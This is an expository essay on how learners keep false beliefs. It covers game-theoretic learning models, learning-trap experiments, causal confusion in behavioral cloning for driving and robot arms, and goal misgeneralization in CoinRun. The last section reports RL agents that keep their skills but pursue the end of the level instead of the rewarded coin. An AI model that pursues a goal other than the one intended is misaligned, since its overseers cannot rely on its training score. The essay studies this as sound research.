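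False beliefs about such situations needn't involve anything supernatural. Fudenberg and Levine describe three players who move in turn. Each can pass or take 1, which ends the game and leaves the others with nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, but suppose the second wrongly expects him to take the 1 and so would take it first. The first player correctly foresees this and takes the 1 immediately. All three end up worse off than if they had passed, and the second player never sees what the third would have done.

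### Which belief survives learning

Fudenberg and Levine study which false beliefs can last by modeling a large population in which people are matched at random each period to play the game. Young people enter with beliefs learned as children, which can be strong but leave some room for doubt. They revise these beliefs correctly based on what happens in their own games, and they leave after a fixed number of periods. They also care about future payoffs, to a degree set by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a payoff in the next period counts for 95% as much as the same payoff now.

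The belief that criminals are more likely to be struck by lightning does not survive when people are patient and live long. Young suspects commit a few crimes to see what happens, because a lifetime of safe crime would be worth a lot to them. Most find that criminals are struck no more often than anyone else, and they keep committing crimes.

In the river game, young suspects experiment too, but honest accusers name them, and enough drown to teach the others that crime isn't worthwhile, so crimes become rare. An accuser then seldom gets a chance to accuse anyone, so he has little reason to find out what would happen if he lied. In an earlier version of the paper, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), Fudenberg and Levine concluded that the law uses "the greatest amount of superstition consistent with patient rational learning".

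Because dead people cannot learn, the model treats each player as something like a family or a gang, which keeps what its members learned. The river belief lasts because too few accusers lie and survive to expose it, not because of the death penalty. The theory explains why there are too few of these accusers.

The result shows only that the river belief can persist. The proof uses initial beliefs that are strong enough to hold, and the game has another stable outcome in which accusers lie and suspects commit crimes. The theory therefore shows how a society could keep the belief once its members had grown up with it, but not how the society came to hold it.

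### What an experiment is worth

Suppose that a test lowers a person's payoff by 1 now and has a 20% chance of revealing a way to raise it by 1 at each later opportunity. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 1 in every later period is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19. If there is an opportunity every period, the expected gain from the test is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, which is well above the 1 given up, so the test is worth running. If each period has only a one-in-fifty chance of bringing an opportunity, the expected gain is 3.8 / 50 = 0.076, which is less than 1, so a rational person won't run the test.

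The suspect in the lightning game is in the first position, since he can commit a crime whenever he likes, and the accuser is in the second.

More patience would not necessarily reverse this. With a discount factor of 0.999, a gain of 1 in every later period has a present value of 999 instead of 19, and a test that produces a gain in one period in fifty has an expected gain of 4. But the number of opportunities depends on how often suspects commit crimes. Suspects commit crimes mainly to learn, and even very patient suspects need only a limited number of crimes to find out that they don't gain from them.

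Suppose each of these patient suspects tries 40 crimes in his life. If lives last 1,000 periods, an accuser encounters a crime once every 25 periods on average, and the test is worth about 5 to him when he starts out. If lives last 100,000 periods, he encounters one every 2,500 periods, and the test is worth 0.08. Fudenberg and Levine prove more generally that an accuser won't experiment if he thinks his chance of having to act is small relative to (1 − *δ*)², where *δ* is the discount factor. For any degree of patience, a long enough life makes crime rare enough to meet this condition.

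The argument therefore depends on first letting lives grow long and then making people more patient. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that if a fixed share of people committed crimes for other reasons, such as anger, enough patience would make testing the belief worthwhile and the belief would collapse. They also say that the model is meant to resemble reality when lives are long but finite. In that case, some people still commit crimes, and some accusers learn that they can gain by lying. Even so, a false belief that people can rarely test is likely to outlast one that anybody can test at any time.

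How well the theory fits Babylon is uncertain. It works for a murder in the town square with one witness who had no connection to the victim. It doesn't work for a man who kills his wife and blames a stranger, because he creates his own opportunity to lie. Fudenberg and Levine say they know little about which kind of crime was more common, but they point out that people grow suspicious of someone who keeps coming forward as a witness, which would keep opportunities to lie rare. The model also assumes that guilt doesn't affect the outcome of the ordeal. If guilty people panicked more or refused to jump, the Babylonians' belief was partly true.

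### When one bad sample ends the search

The accuser never collects any evidence about lying, but even a learner who collects evidence can stop too soon. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild treated a seller's choice of price as a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how much each pays on average. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts his finding that even the policy that earns the most on average can leave the seller charging the wrong price forever. McLennan later showed that this can happen even if the seller can choose any price in a range.

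Suppose a shop's old price reliably earns 1 a day. A new price has a 25% chance of being better, earning 4 on half of all days and nothing on the others, for an average of 2. Otherwise, it would never earn anything. The discount factor is 0.9.

Trying the new price for a day costs 0.5 on average and has a 12.5% chance of producing a sale, which would prove that the new price is better. The shop would then earn an extra 1 every day, worth 9 in total after discounting. The trial is therefore worth 0.125 × 9 = 1.125, so the shop should go ahead. If there is no sale that day, the chance that the new price is better falls to one in seven. A second trial would cost 0.71 and be worth only 0.64, so the shop should return to the old price for good.

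But a better price also brings no sale on half of all days. Half of the shops that would have gained from the new price therefore drop it after one day and never learn that it was better, even though each made the best decision it could. Patience makes this mistake rarer but does not eliminate it. A shop with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up only after five days without a sale, which happens to one in 32 of the shops that would have gained.

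Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of error the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They suggested that the effect could explain why people and organizations avoid risk and resist change, tendencies that others usually attribute to their character or culture.

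The effect also biases beliefs in one direction. Suppose every meal at a restaurant is equally likely to score +1 or −1, so the true average is 0. Diners whose first meal is bad never return, and their opinion stays at −1. Those whose first meal is good return once, and their average is then 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average opinion across all diners is −0.25, although no single meal was misleading. The bias arises because only diners who overrate the restaurant return and get a chance to correct their opinion.

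Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias can arise even when nobody stays away altogether. If disappointed diners go back once and pleased ones three times, the average opinion is still −0.125. He notes that the same process can distort online reviews. Few customers buy products with bad reviews, so few write the reviews that would correct the impression.

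### The beekeeper experiments

The seller and the diners were misled by chance. The psychologists Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that people can get stuck even when the same choice always has the same result. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers who collect honey from hives. The cartoon bees came in 16 varieties, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. A quarter of the varieties were dangerous, namely those with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. Each player saw 64 hives.

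One group learned what kind of bees a hive held only if they harvested from it. The other group also learned this about the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also more closely fit a single-feature rule, such as avoiding every bee with spots. The second group did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of its members harvested from nearly every hive.

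Avoiding all spotted bees seems to work perfectly because it prevents every sting, but half of the bees avoided are friendly. For every 16 varieties, this rule earns 16 cents, while the correct rule earns 24.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, called such a stable false belief a learning trap and studied it in further experiments. According to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, about 20% of the participants learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a rule with one feature. Earlier simulations had suggested that fewer people would fall into the trap if each bee had unique markings or if some features were sometimes hidden. Rich and Gureckis tested both changes with people, and also made the outcomes partly random. None of the three changes reduced the number who fell into the trap.

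These players kept a belief that Fudenberg and Levine's patient, rational learners would probably have tested. The belief was one step off the path, since a single harvest from an avoided hive could show it was false, and players had the chance to try this on half of all trials. After the first 16 hives, the correct rule was worth up to 24 cents more over the rest of the game, while a test risked 10 cents. The theory thus describes false beliefs that even ideal learners keep, and real people keep others as well.

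Simulations by Rich and Gureckis suggest why. Their model gradually learns to pay more attention to features that have predicted outcomes. Once it attends only to spots, it can't tell friendly spotted bees from dangerous ones, so one sting counts against them all. The model fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the hives it harvested from, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives. The trap therefore arises because the evidence depends on the learner's beliefs, not because there is too little of it. In the terms of the first section, the learner's own policy keeps the intervention rate low.

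### Random errors, newcomers and outsiders

People who sometimes act by mistake run experiments they would never have chosen. Suppose everyone makes a mistake once in 1,000 opportunities. A suspect who believes in the lightning then commits an accidental crime about once in 1,000 periods, but a crime followed by an accidental lie happens only about once in a million. Even that is enough to correct the false belief eventually, because every situation comes up in some fixed share of periods. The false belief can survive, however, if mistakes become rarer with practice. If the chance of a mistake in period *t* is 1/*t*, the expected number of accidental crimes grows without limit, while the expected number followed by a lie stays below 1.65, however long people live.

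*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) analyzes a parallel case in markets, where sellers use learning rules to set their prices. If they explore too little, prices can stay above the competitive level because no seller gathers the evidence that would change them. This is a failure to learn, though an observer might take it for collusion. If the sellers keep exploring, only the competitive outcome remains, and their losses from imperfect knowledge shrank in all 18 simulated market configurations.

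New people have mixed effects on the belief. They may experiment more. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better. In the river game, however, newcomers have grown up with the belief, and accusers who have learned that they can gain by lying take that knowledge with them when they leave. New suspects also experiment with crime, which gives accusers their opportunities. Turnover therefore weakens the belief only if newcomers test what they have learned about the river, or if those who know the truth pass it on.

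An outsider who doesn't share the belief could do more. If everyone could see a liar prosper, the whole town might learn from a single false accusation. But in the model, people see only the results of their own games, and a real liar would have good reason to hide his lie. People may therefore have to learn from others' choices without knowing the results.

Budiono and colleagues tested this with the bees. In the control groups of two experiments, none of the 38 trapped players found the correct rule when left alone for another 64 hives. In one experiment, 25 trapped players watched the choices of a partner, in fact a program, that followed the correct rule. About a third adopted the rule, although they never saw whether the partner got honey or stings. In the other experiment, the researchers also told players their partner's rule, and 80% of the 25 whose partner followed the correct rule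 learned it.

A partner trapped by the other one-feature rule could have helped too, because it harvested from hives the player was wrongly avoiding. But fewer than 10% of players escaped the trap after watching such a partner, and just over 30% did when they were also told its rule. Some copied the partner's wrong rule. Budiono and colleagues suggest that others dismissed the partner as incompetent because it avoided hives they knew to be friendly.

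*Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 adults. Nearly 40% of trapped players switched to the correct rule after watching someone use it. Of those who watched someone use the same wrong rule they were using, 93% kept it. An outsider can break a self-confirming belief, but only by acting differently from the people who hold it, and even then most of the trapped players did not find the correct rule.

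## A driving policy that brakes because the brake light is on

The trapped beekeepers could watch a partner's choices but not what those choices earned. Engineers often train machines in the same way, using behavioral cloning. They record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a policy to predict the expert's actions from the sensor readings at each moment. The policy receives no reward and doesn't act until training is over. The method dates to 1964 and is still popular because it needs little more than recordings.

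*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees a camera image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The symptom to look for is a policy that, given more information, predicts the expert better but performs worse.

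### Why the light predicts the braking

A pedestrian is in the road and the driver is braking. A tenth of a second later, the camera probably still shows the pedestrian, and it shows the brake light on because the driver braked. The driver keeps braking because of the pedestrian. The light has no influence on the driver, but it usually appears together with the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action, taken together, a confounder because they influence both the light and, through the pedestrian, the driver's next action.

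Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording has 10,000 frames and contains 20 stops for pedestrians. At each stop the driver brakes for 50 frames, for as long as the pedestrian is in the road. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, so it comes on one frame late and goes off one frame late:

| Pedestrian in the road | Light | Frames | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
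| Yes | On | 980 | Always |
| Yes | Off | 20 | Always |
| No | On | 20 | Never |
| No | Off | 8,980 | Never |

A policy that brakes whenever the light is on errs once at the start and once at the end of each stop, for a total of 40 errors, or 0.4% of frames. Suppose the network could also learn to look for pedestrians, but would detect them poorly and get 1% of frames wrong. Training lowers the prediction error, so it favors the light. The intervention rate *e* is only 0.4% here, because the light matches the presence of a pedestrian in all but 40 frames, and that is too low to offset the 1% error rate of the correct rule.

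On the road, the brake light depends on the policy's own braking. It is off at the start, so the policy never brakes. If a glitch made the policy brake once, the light would come on and the policy would never stop braking.

The driver brakes in 980 of the 1,000 frames with the light on, so *P*(brake | light on) is 98%. But *P*(brake | do(light on)) is only 10%, the driver's overall braking rate, because switching on the light by hand would not change what the driver does. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the correct causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which.

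### Adding the previous action to the input

To see whether real training produces this error, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on five tasks and gave some of them an extra input, the expert's previous action, which correlates with its current one. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was given as an extra number, and the comparison clones got random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small digit in the corner of the screen, and the comparison clones saw the unaltered screen.

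Both kinds of clone predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. The comparison clones approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match them or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison clones did but scored lower.

These correlates were artificial, but natural ones can have a similar effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and others, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy saw where its own car had recently been, and the other did not:

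| Policy | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but drove little more than half as far. Interventions and collisions varied so much that the two policies' ranges overlap, so distance is the clearer evidence. The comparison can't show which part of the history misled the policy.

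### Cars that do not start again, and policies that copy themselves

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found an error of this kind in a driving simulator. Their policies received a camera image and the car's current speed, which they needed to learn when to accelerate or brake. But a car standing at a red light in one frame is almost always still standing in the next, so in the recordings low speed is correlated with not accelerating. The trained policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers called this the inertia problem, and counted it whenever a car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit.

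A larger share of drives failed in this way as the researchers increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. In most conditions the policies drove best when trained on only 10 hours. The researchers' explanation is that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so additional hours mostly repeat those behaviors and contain few of the rare events. In other words, more data did not raise *e*. But the recordings all came from one simulated town, so overfitting to that town may account for some of the decline. The same recordings are also evidently consistent with more than one rule, because two policies that differed only in their random training seed failed in different ways. One mostly hit other vehicles, and the other more often stopped until time ran out.

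According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the problem is worst in models that receive the car's speed or previous commands as input. Removing these inputs does not always help, because a network can often infer them. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers may give the policy several frames in a row. The policy can then use the changes between frames to infer what the driver just did.

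Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the result the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the driver switches from the brake to the throttle. It would get 299 frames right in a 300-frame recording, but when the policy itself drives, it never sets off.

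The researchers tested for copying in six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities so that a policy needed two consecutive frames to estimate them. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with errors about 3 to 38 times smaller. The clones tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on robots where this gap was wider. Some HalfCheetah clones never began to move, and a clone of the two-legged Walker2D kept its right knee extended until it fell over.

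On five of the six robots, however, policies that saw two frames did better than policies that saw one. The second frame provided the velocities the policy needed, and copying cancelled only part of that gain. A designer who compares the two versions and sees that the second frame helped could therefore easily miss the problem.

### Choosing among a billion causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the true causes in MountainCar from the recordings alone, by measuring how many bits of information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The planted previous action carried 0.654, so it was a better predictor than one of the true causes.

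Standard causal discovery methods check whether an input still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. Each of the three inputs added less than 0.03 bits in this test, so none appeared to be a cause. This is because the car's present state follows from its previous state and the push it received. Once those are known, the present state adds no new information, even though the expert responds to it.

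Their remedy therefore relies on interventions. If the policy has *n* inputs, and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a network for each would be impractical, so they train a single network for all of them. For each training example, they draw a random graph, set the inputs that are not causes in that graph to zero, and tell the network which ones they removed. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. After training, it can act according to any of the graphs.

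The algorithm then chooses a graph by running the policies. In each episode, it picks a graph, runs the network with that graph and records the total reward. It then fits a weight to each input that estimates how much using that input raises or lowers the episode's reward. Graphs that contain inputs with high weights are more likely to be picked for the next episode. In the end, the algorithm keeps the inputs that raise the reward.

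Suppose the driving policy has only two inputs, pedestrian and light. It scores 10 if it uses only the pedestrian, 2 if it uses both, and 0 if it uses only the light or neither. Its average score is 6 with the pedestrian and 0 without, so the pedestrian gets a weight of 6. Its average is 1 with the light and 5 without, so the light gets a weight of −4. The algorithm keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion graphs but only 30 weights to estimate. The shortcut relies on the inputs' contributions roughly adding up, and it could fail if two inputs were useful only in combination.

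In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct graph after tens of episodes. The Atari games were harder, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. De Haan and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each screen into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown, hoping each number would represent one feature of the game. The compression lowered the scores somewhat, even without the planted digit. Compared with those lower scores, the method fully made up for the harm done by the digit in Pong and UpNDown, and partly in Enduro. When they varied the numbers that the method had rejected in Pong, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place, so the method had rejected the right numbers.

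The method depends on inputs that are already separated in this way. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, so that each number contained some of the previous action. The score fell from −137 to −145 when they chose the graph by running policies, and from −140 to −165 when they chose it by asking the expert (scores closer to zero are better). A camera image from a real car doesn't come with a list of separate features, and they tested the method only in simplified settings.

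### What it costs to ask the expert

A policy that learns on the road by trial and error may hurt somebody, so the alternative is to go back to the expert. The researchers run the policies to collect a range of situations, select those in which the candidate graphs lead to the most different actions, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They then choose the graph whose policy matches the expert's answers.

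The usual way to ask an expert is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011. The cloned policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the engineers add these answers to the training data and train again. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger as the extension of behavioral cloning designed for policies that stray from what the expert showed them.

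In the invented example, DAgger would correct the brake-light error without any analysis of causes. Suppose that the policy drives another 10,000 frames in a simulator and meets as many pedestrians as the driver did. It doesn't brake for them, so the light stays off, and the expert marks 1,000 frames as wrong. Adding these frames to the original recording supplies the cases it lacked and brings the light rule's errors to 1,040 in 20,000, compared with 200 for a policy that looks for pedestrians and is wrong 1% of the time. Training now favors the policy that looks for pedestrians.

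But DAgger needs many answers from the expert. With the previous action among the inputs, it took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach rewards that de Haan and colleagues achieved with far fewer, because they asked the expert only about situations that distinguished between causal graphs. Human experts may also find the questions hard to answer, since a driver watching a recording has to say how hard to brake without feeling the car respond.

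In their own version, asking the expert did not work on Atari. The researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the score. The copycat at the red light shows the same problem, since it agrees with the driver in all but one frame and still fails completely.

Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) works without questioning the expert. It lets the policy act during training, as in reinforcement learning, and rewards it when a second network fails to distinguish its behavior from the expert's. The planted previous action did not significantly affect GAIL's performance in Hopper, presumably because a policy that acts on the wrong cue soon behaves unlike the expert. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for the graph method, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games.

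### Removing the correlate without new experience

Other remedies use only the recordings, but the engineer must know which correlate to remove. Wen and colleagues trained a network whose first part turns the two frames into features and whose second part chooses an action from them. They also trained an opponent network to predict the previous action from the features, and trained the first part to make those predictions fail.

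Removing all information about the previous action would hurt the policy, because the right next action is usually the same as the previous one. The solution was to give the opponent the expert's next action as well. The features can then keep whatever the two actions have in common, since hiding it would not make the opponent's guesses any worse. Training only needs to remove the information about the previous action that doesn't help choose the next one.

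The table gives the average reward for three of the six robots. Wen and colleagues ran the other methods for comparison:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Opponent network, Wen and colleagues | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Choice of graph, de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 questions | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
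| DAgger, 1,000 questions | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The graph method did worse than plain cloning in all three, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its failure to separate the inputs. Their own method asked no questions and roughly matched or beat DAgger with 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, DAgger was clearly better in Walker2D and slightly better in the other two.

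In Hopper, a version that used the opponent but not the rest of the method earned a reward of 683, more than twice that of the plain clone, but its error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times as large. Choosing the policy that better predicted the expert would therefore have selected the one that earned less reward. The method did not yet improve results significantly when the inputs were images.

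Codevilla and colleagues used a milder remedy for the inertia problem. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would learn to use free space, curves and traffic lights and depend less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% and 56%), and some cars still failed to start.

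### Whether the error is causal at all

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures come from distribution shift rather than causal confusion. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use, and the policy's own actions make it worse. Suppose that a cloned policy errs once in 1,000 decisions in situations the expert visited, and that a task takes 100 decisions. If errors did not lead to further errors, the policy would average 0.1 errors per task. But an error may take the policy into a situation the expert never showed it, where it keeps making errors until the task ends. The worst-case bound is then the square of the number of decisions times the error rate, which is 10 errors per task. DAgger brings the bound back to 0.1 because the expert also provides the correct actions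 for situations the policy reaches by mistake.

They also dispute that there is a confounder. In the causal graph of de Haan and colleagues, the previous state and action influence the expert's next action only through the present state. The policy sees the whole present state, so the past gives it no further information about that action. In the table of frames, the light alone is misleading because the driver brakes in 98% of the frames where it is on. But the table also has 20 frames with a pedestrian and no light, in which the driver always brakes, and 20 with the light and no pedestrian, in which the driver never does. With enough such frames, a network that could represent the driver's rule would learn it by ordinary cloning.

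On this reading, the remedy depends on what the network can represent and what the recordings cover, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the network can represent the expert's rule, collecting more demonstrations is enough. If it can't, but the expert has visited every situation the policy will get into, engineers can run the policy in a simulator and give more weight to the recorded frames that resemble what it encounters there. If the expert hasn't visited some of those situations, someone has to ask the expert what to do in them.

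The invented example is in the middle category because the network detects pedestrians imperfectly. Frames with a pedestrian and no light make up 1,000 of 10,000 in the policy's own driving, compared with 20 in the recording. If an engineer counts each of those 20 frames 50 times, the light rule has an error rate of about 10% and the pedestrian rule 1%. This reweighting corrects the error without a causal graph or any questions to the driver.

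Some evidence supports Spencer and colleagues. They report that plain cloning does very well on the field's common benchmarks when the network is unrestricted. In the 2019 experiments, some of the clones that saw the previous action also caught up when they got many more demonstrations, as expected if the problem was too little data. The inertia problem got worse with more hours of driving, but that doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because the extra hours came from the same town and may have contained too few of the situations the policies later got into.

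In both explanations, the policy relies on the brake light, and its own driving then changes how often the light and a pedestrian occur together. They disagree about whether the recordings already contain the information needed to correct this. If the light and the pedestrian occur separately even occasionally, the recordings do contain it, and Spencer and colleagues are right that better use of the data is enough. If the light was on in exactly the frames that showed a pedestrian, reweighting the data could not help, because no frame would show one without the other. Training larger networks on more recordings of the same kind would distinguish the two explanations. If the policy then stopped relying on the light, the cause was limited data or a limited network.

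The exception, which Spencer and colleagues concede, is an expert who responds to something the recordings leave out. Suppose the driver brakes at the sound of a siren, and the car records no sound. The light then helps to predict what the driver will do, because braking a moment ago suggests a siren. A clone will therefore use the light however many frames it is given. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies such hidden confounders in imitation and in learning from recorded outcomes, using the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A learner without data on the season may predict that higher prices always sell more tickets. The causal description is necessary here because more of the same data would not remove the error.

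### The white bookshelf

Robot arms have since learned similar errors from real demonstrations. In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues gave a robot the task of taking a particular book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, it has to pull vertically so that the other book doesn't fall. The researchers collected 120 demonstrations:

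| Situation | Background | Right pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Each pull appears 60 times, but a robot that chose its pull only by the background, pulling horizontally whenever it was white, would be right in 100 of the 120 cases. In tests with a white background, the trained policy succeeded in only 11 of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally even though there was a book on top, and that book fell.

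The correlation broke in one demonstration out of six, a much higher rate than in the brake-light example. The other book was in plain view of the camera, and a rule based on that book would have fitted every demonstration. So a high intervention rate doesn't guarantee that a policy learns the right cause, at least not from about a hundred demonstrations. One weakness of the test is that the background was always white. The failures are consistent with the policy relying on the color, but confirming this would take a test with the same books in front of a dark background.

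Agia and colleagues corrected the policy by removing demonstrations from its training data. They let it attempt the task 25 times and recorded each success and failure. They then estimated how its success rate would change if each demonstration counted for slightly more in training, using influence functions, which approximate this effect without retraining the policy each time. The most harmful demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. The policy had trained on about 90% of the 120 demonstrations, chosen at random. After the researchers removed half of that training set and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. With 25 attempts for each policy, chance would rarely produce such a difference.

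Another method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful attempts from states in failed ones, and keeps the demonstrations that look most like successes. Because the robot failed when there was a book on top, the classifier apparently mistook that book for the cause of failure. Choosing demonstrations on that basis would remove the ones that show the vertical pull and strengthen the correlation with the background. Engineers who diagnose a failure by comparing good runs with bad ones can make the same kind of mistake as the policy they are trying to repair.

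This work is part of Agia's 2026 dissertation on making robots dependable after training, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a robot trained in many settings not to need such repairs. Agia and colleagues partly tested this with π0, a general-purpose robot policy already trained on a large and varied set of tasks. They fine-tuned it to tuck a bin under a shelf, but did not try it on the bookshelf.

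Two thirds of the demonstrations for that task showed the robot sliding the bin, and the rest showed it picking the bin up and moving it. Before the test, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to the robot's camera. A policy trained only on this task slid the bin every time and always failed. π0, which had also been trained on other tasks, did better, but that training had not taught it to prefer picking the bin up, and it could not do the task reliably until the researchers removed some of the sliding demonstrations.

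## A game agent that runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin

The clones and robot arms of the previous section learned from recordings. A reinforcement learning agent instead acts during training and receives rewards for some of the outcomes. Experiments with a simple video game show that it may still fail to learn what produces the reward, even when every reward is correct.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past several obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

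In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw the pixels on the screen, got 10 points for each coin, and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

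Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent's score can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that kept moving right while randomly running, jumping or ducking got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

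Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this another way in *Goal Misgeneralization*, by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had apparently been bumping into coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

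### How many moved coins were enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in 0 to 20% of each agent's training levels. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was always moved. With random placement in 2% of training levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, apparently at about a third of the rate seen with 0%. Larger shares reduced these failures further.

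This is one of the few measurements of how many interventions a learner needs. The wrong rule fails in fewer than 2% of training levels, because running right often gets a moved coin anyway. If it does so in 55.5% of the levels with a moved coin, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, the rule fails in only 0.9% of training levels. It then loses an average of about 0.09 points per level, when a coin is worth 10. In the first section's terms, the extra cost of learning to look for the coin must have been small for such a weak signal to matter.

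But 0.9% of a very long training run is still many attempts. Since a level lasts at most 1,000 steps, 200 million steps include at least 200,000 attempts. About 4,000 of these would have had a moved coin, and running right would have missed it in about 1,800. Exceptions made up a much larger share of the bookshelf robot's demonstrations, one in six, but there were only 20 of them. This comparison fits the idea that the number of exceptions matters as well as their share, though it is weak evidence because the two systems differ in many other ways.

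Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level but kept it near the end. One agent, trained with the coin always in the last 20% of the level, learned to get coins anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one.

The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. These agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

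The difference may come from the layout of the two games. A CoinRun character passes through nearly the whole level on its way to the right, so an agent that has learned to stop for a coin near the end can also stop for one placed earlier. In a maze, the agent has to choose a direction at the start. If the cheese is always near the corner, heading for the corner first works well in every training level.

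### Why the agent's own exploration did not help

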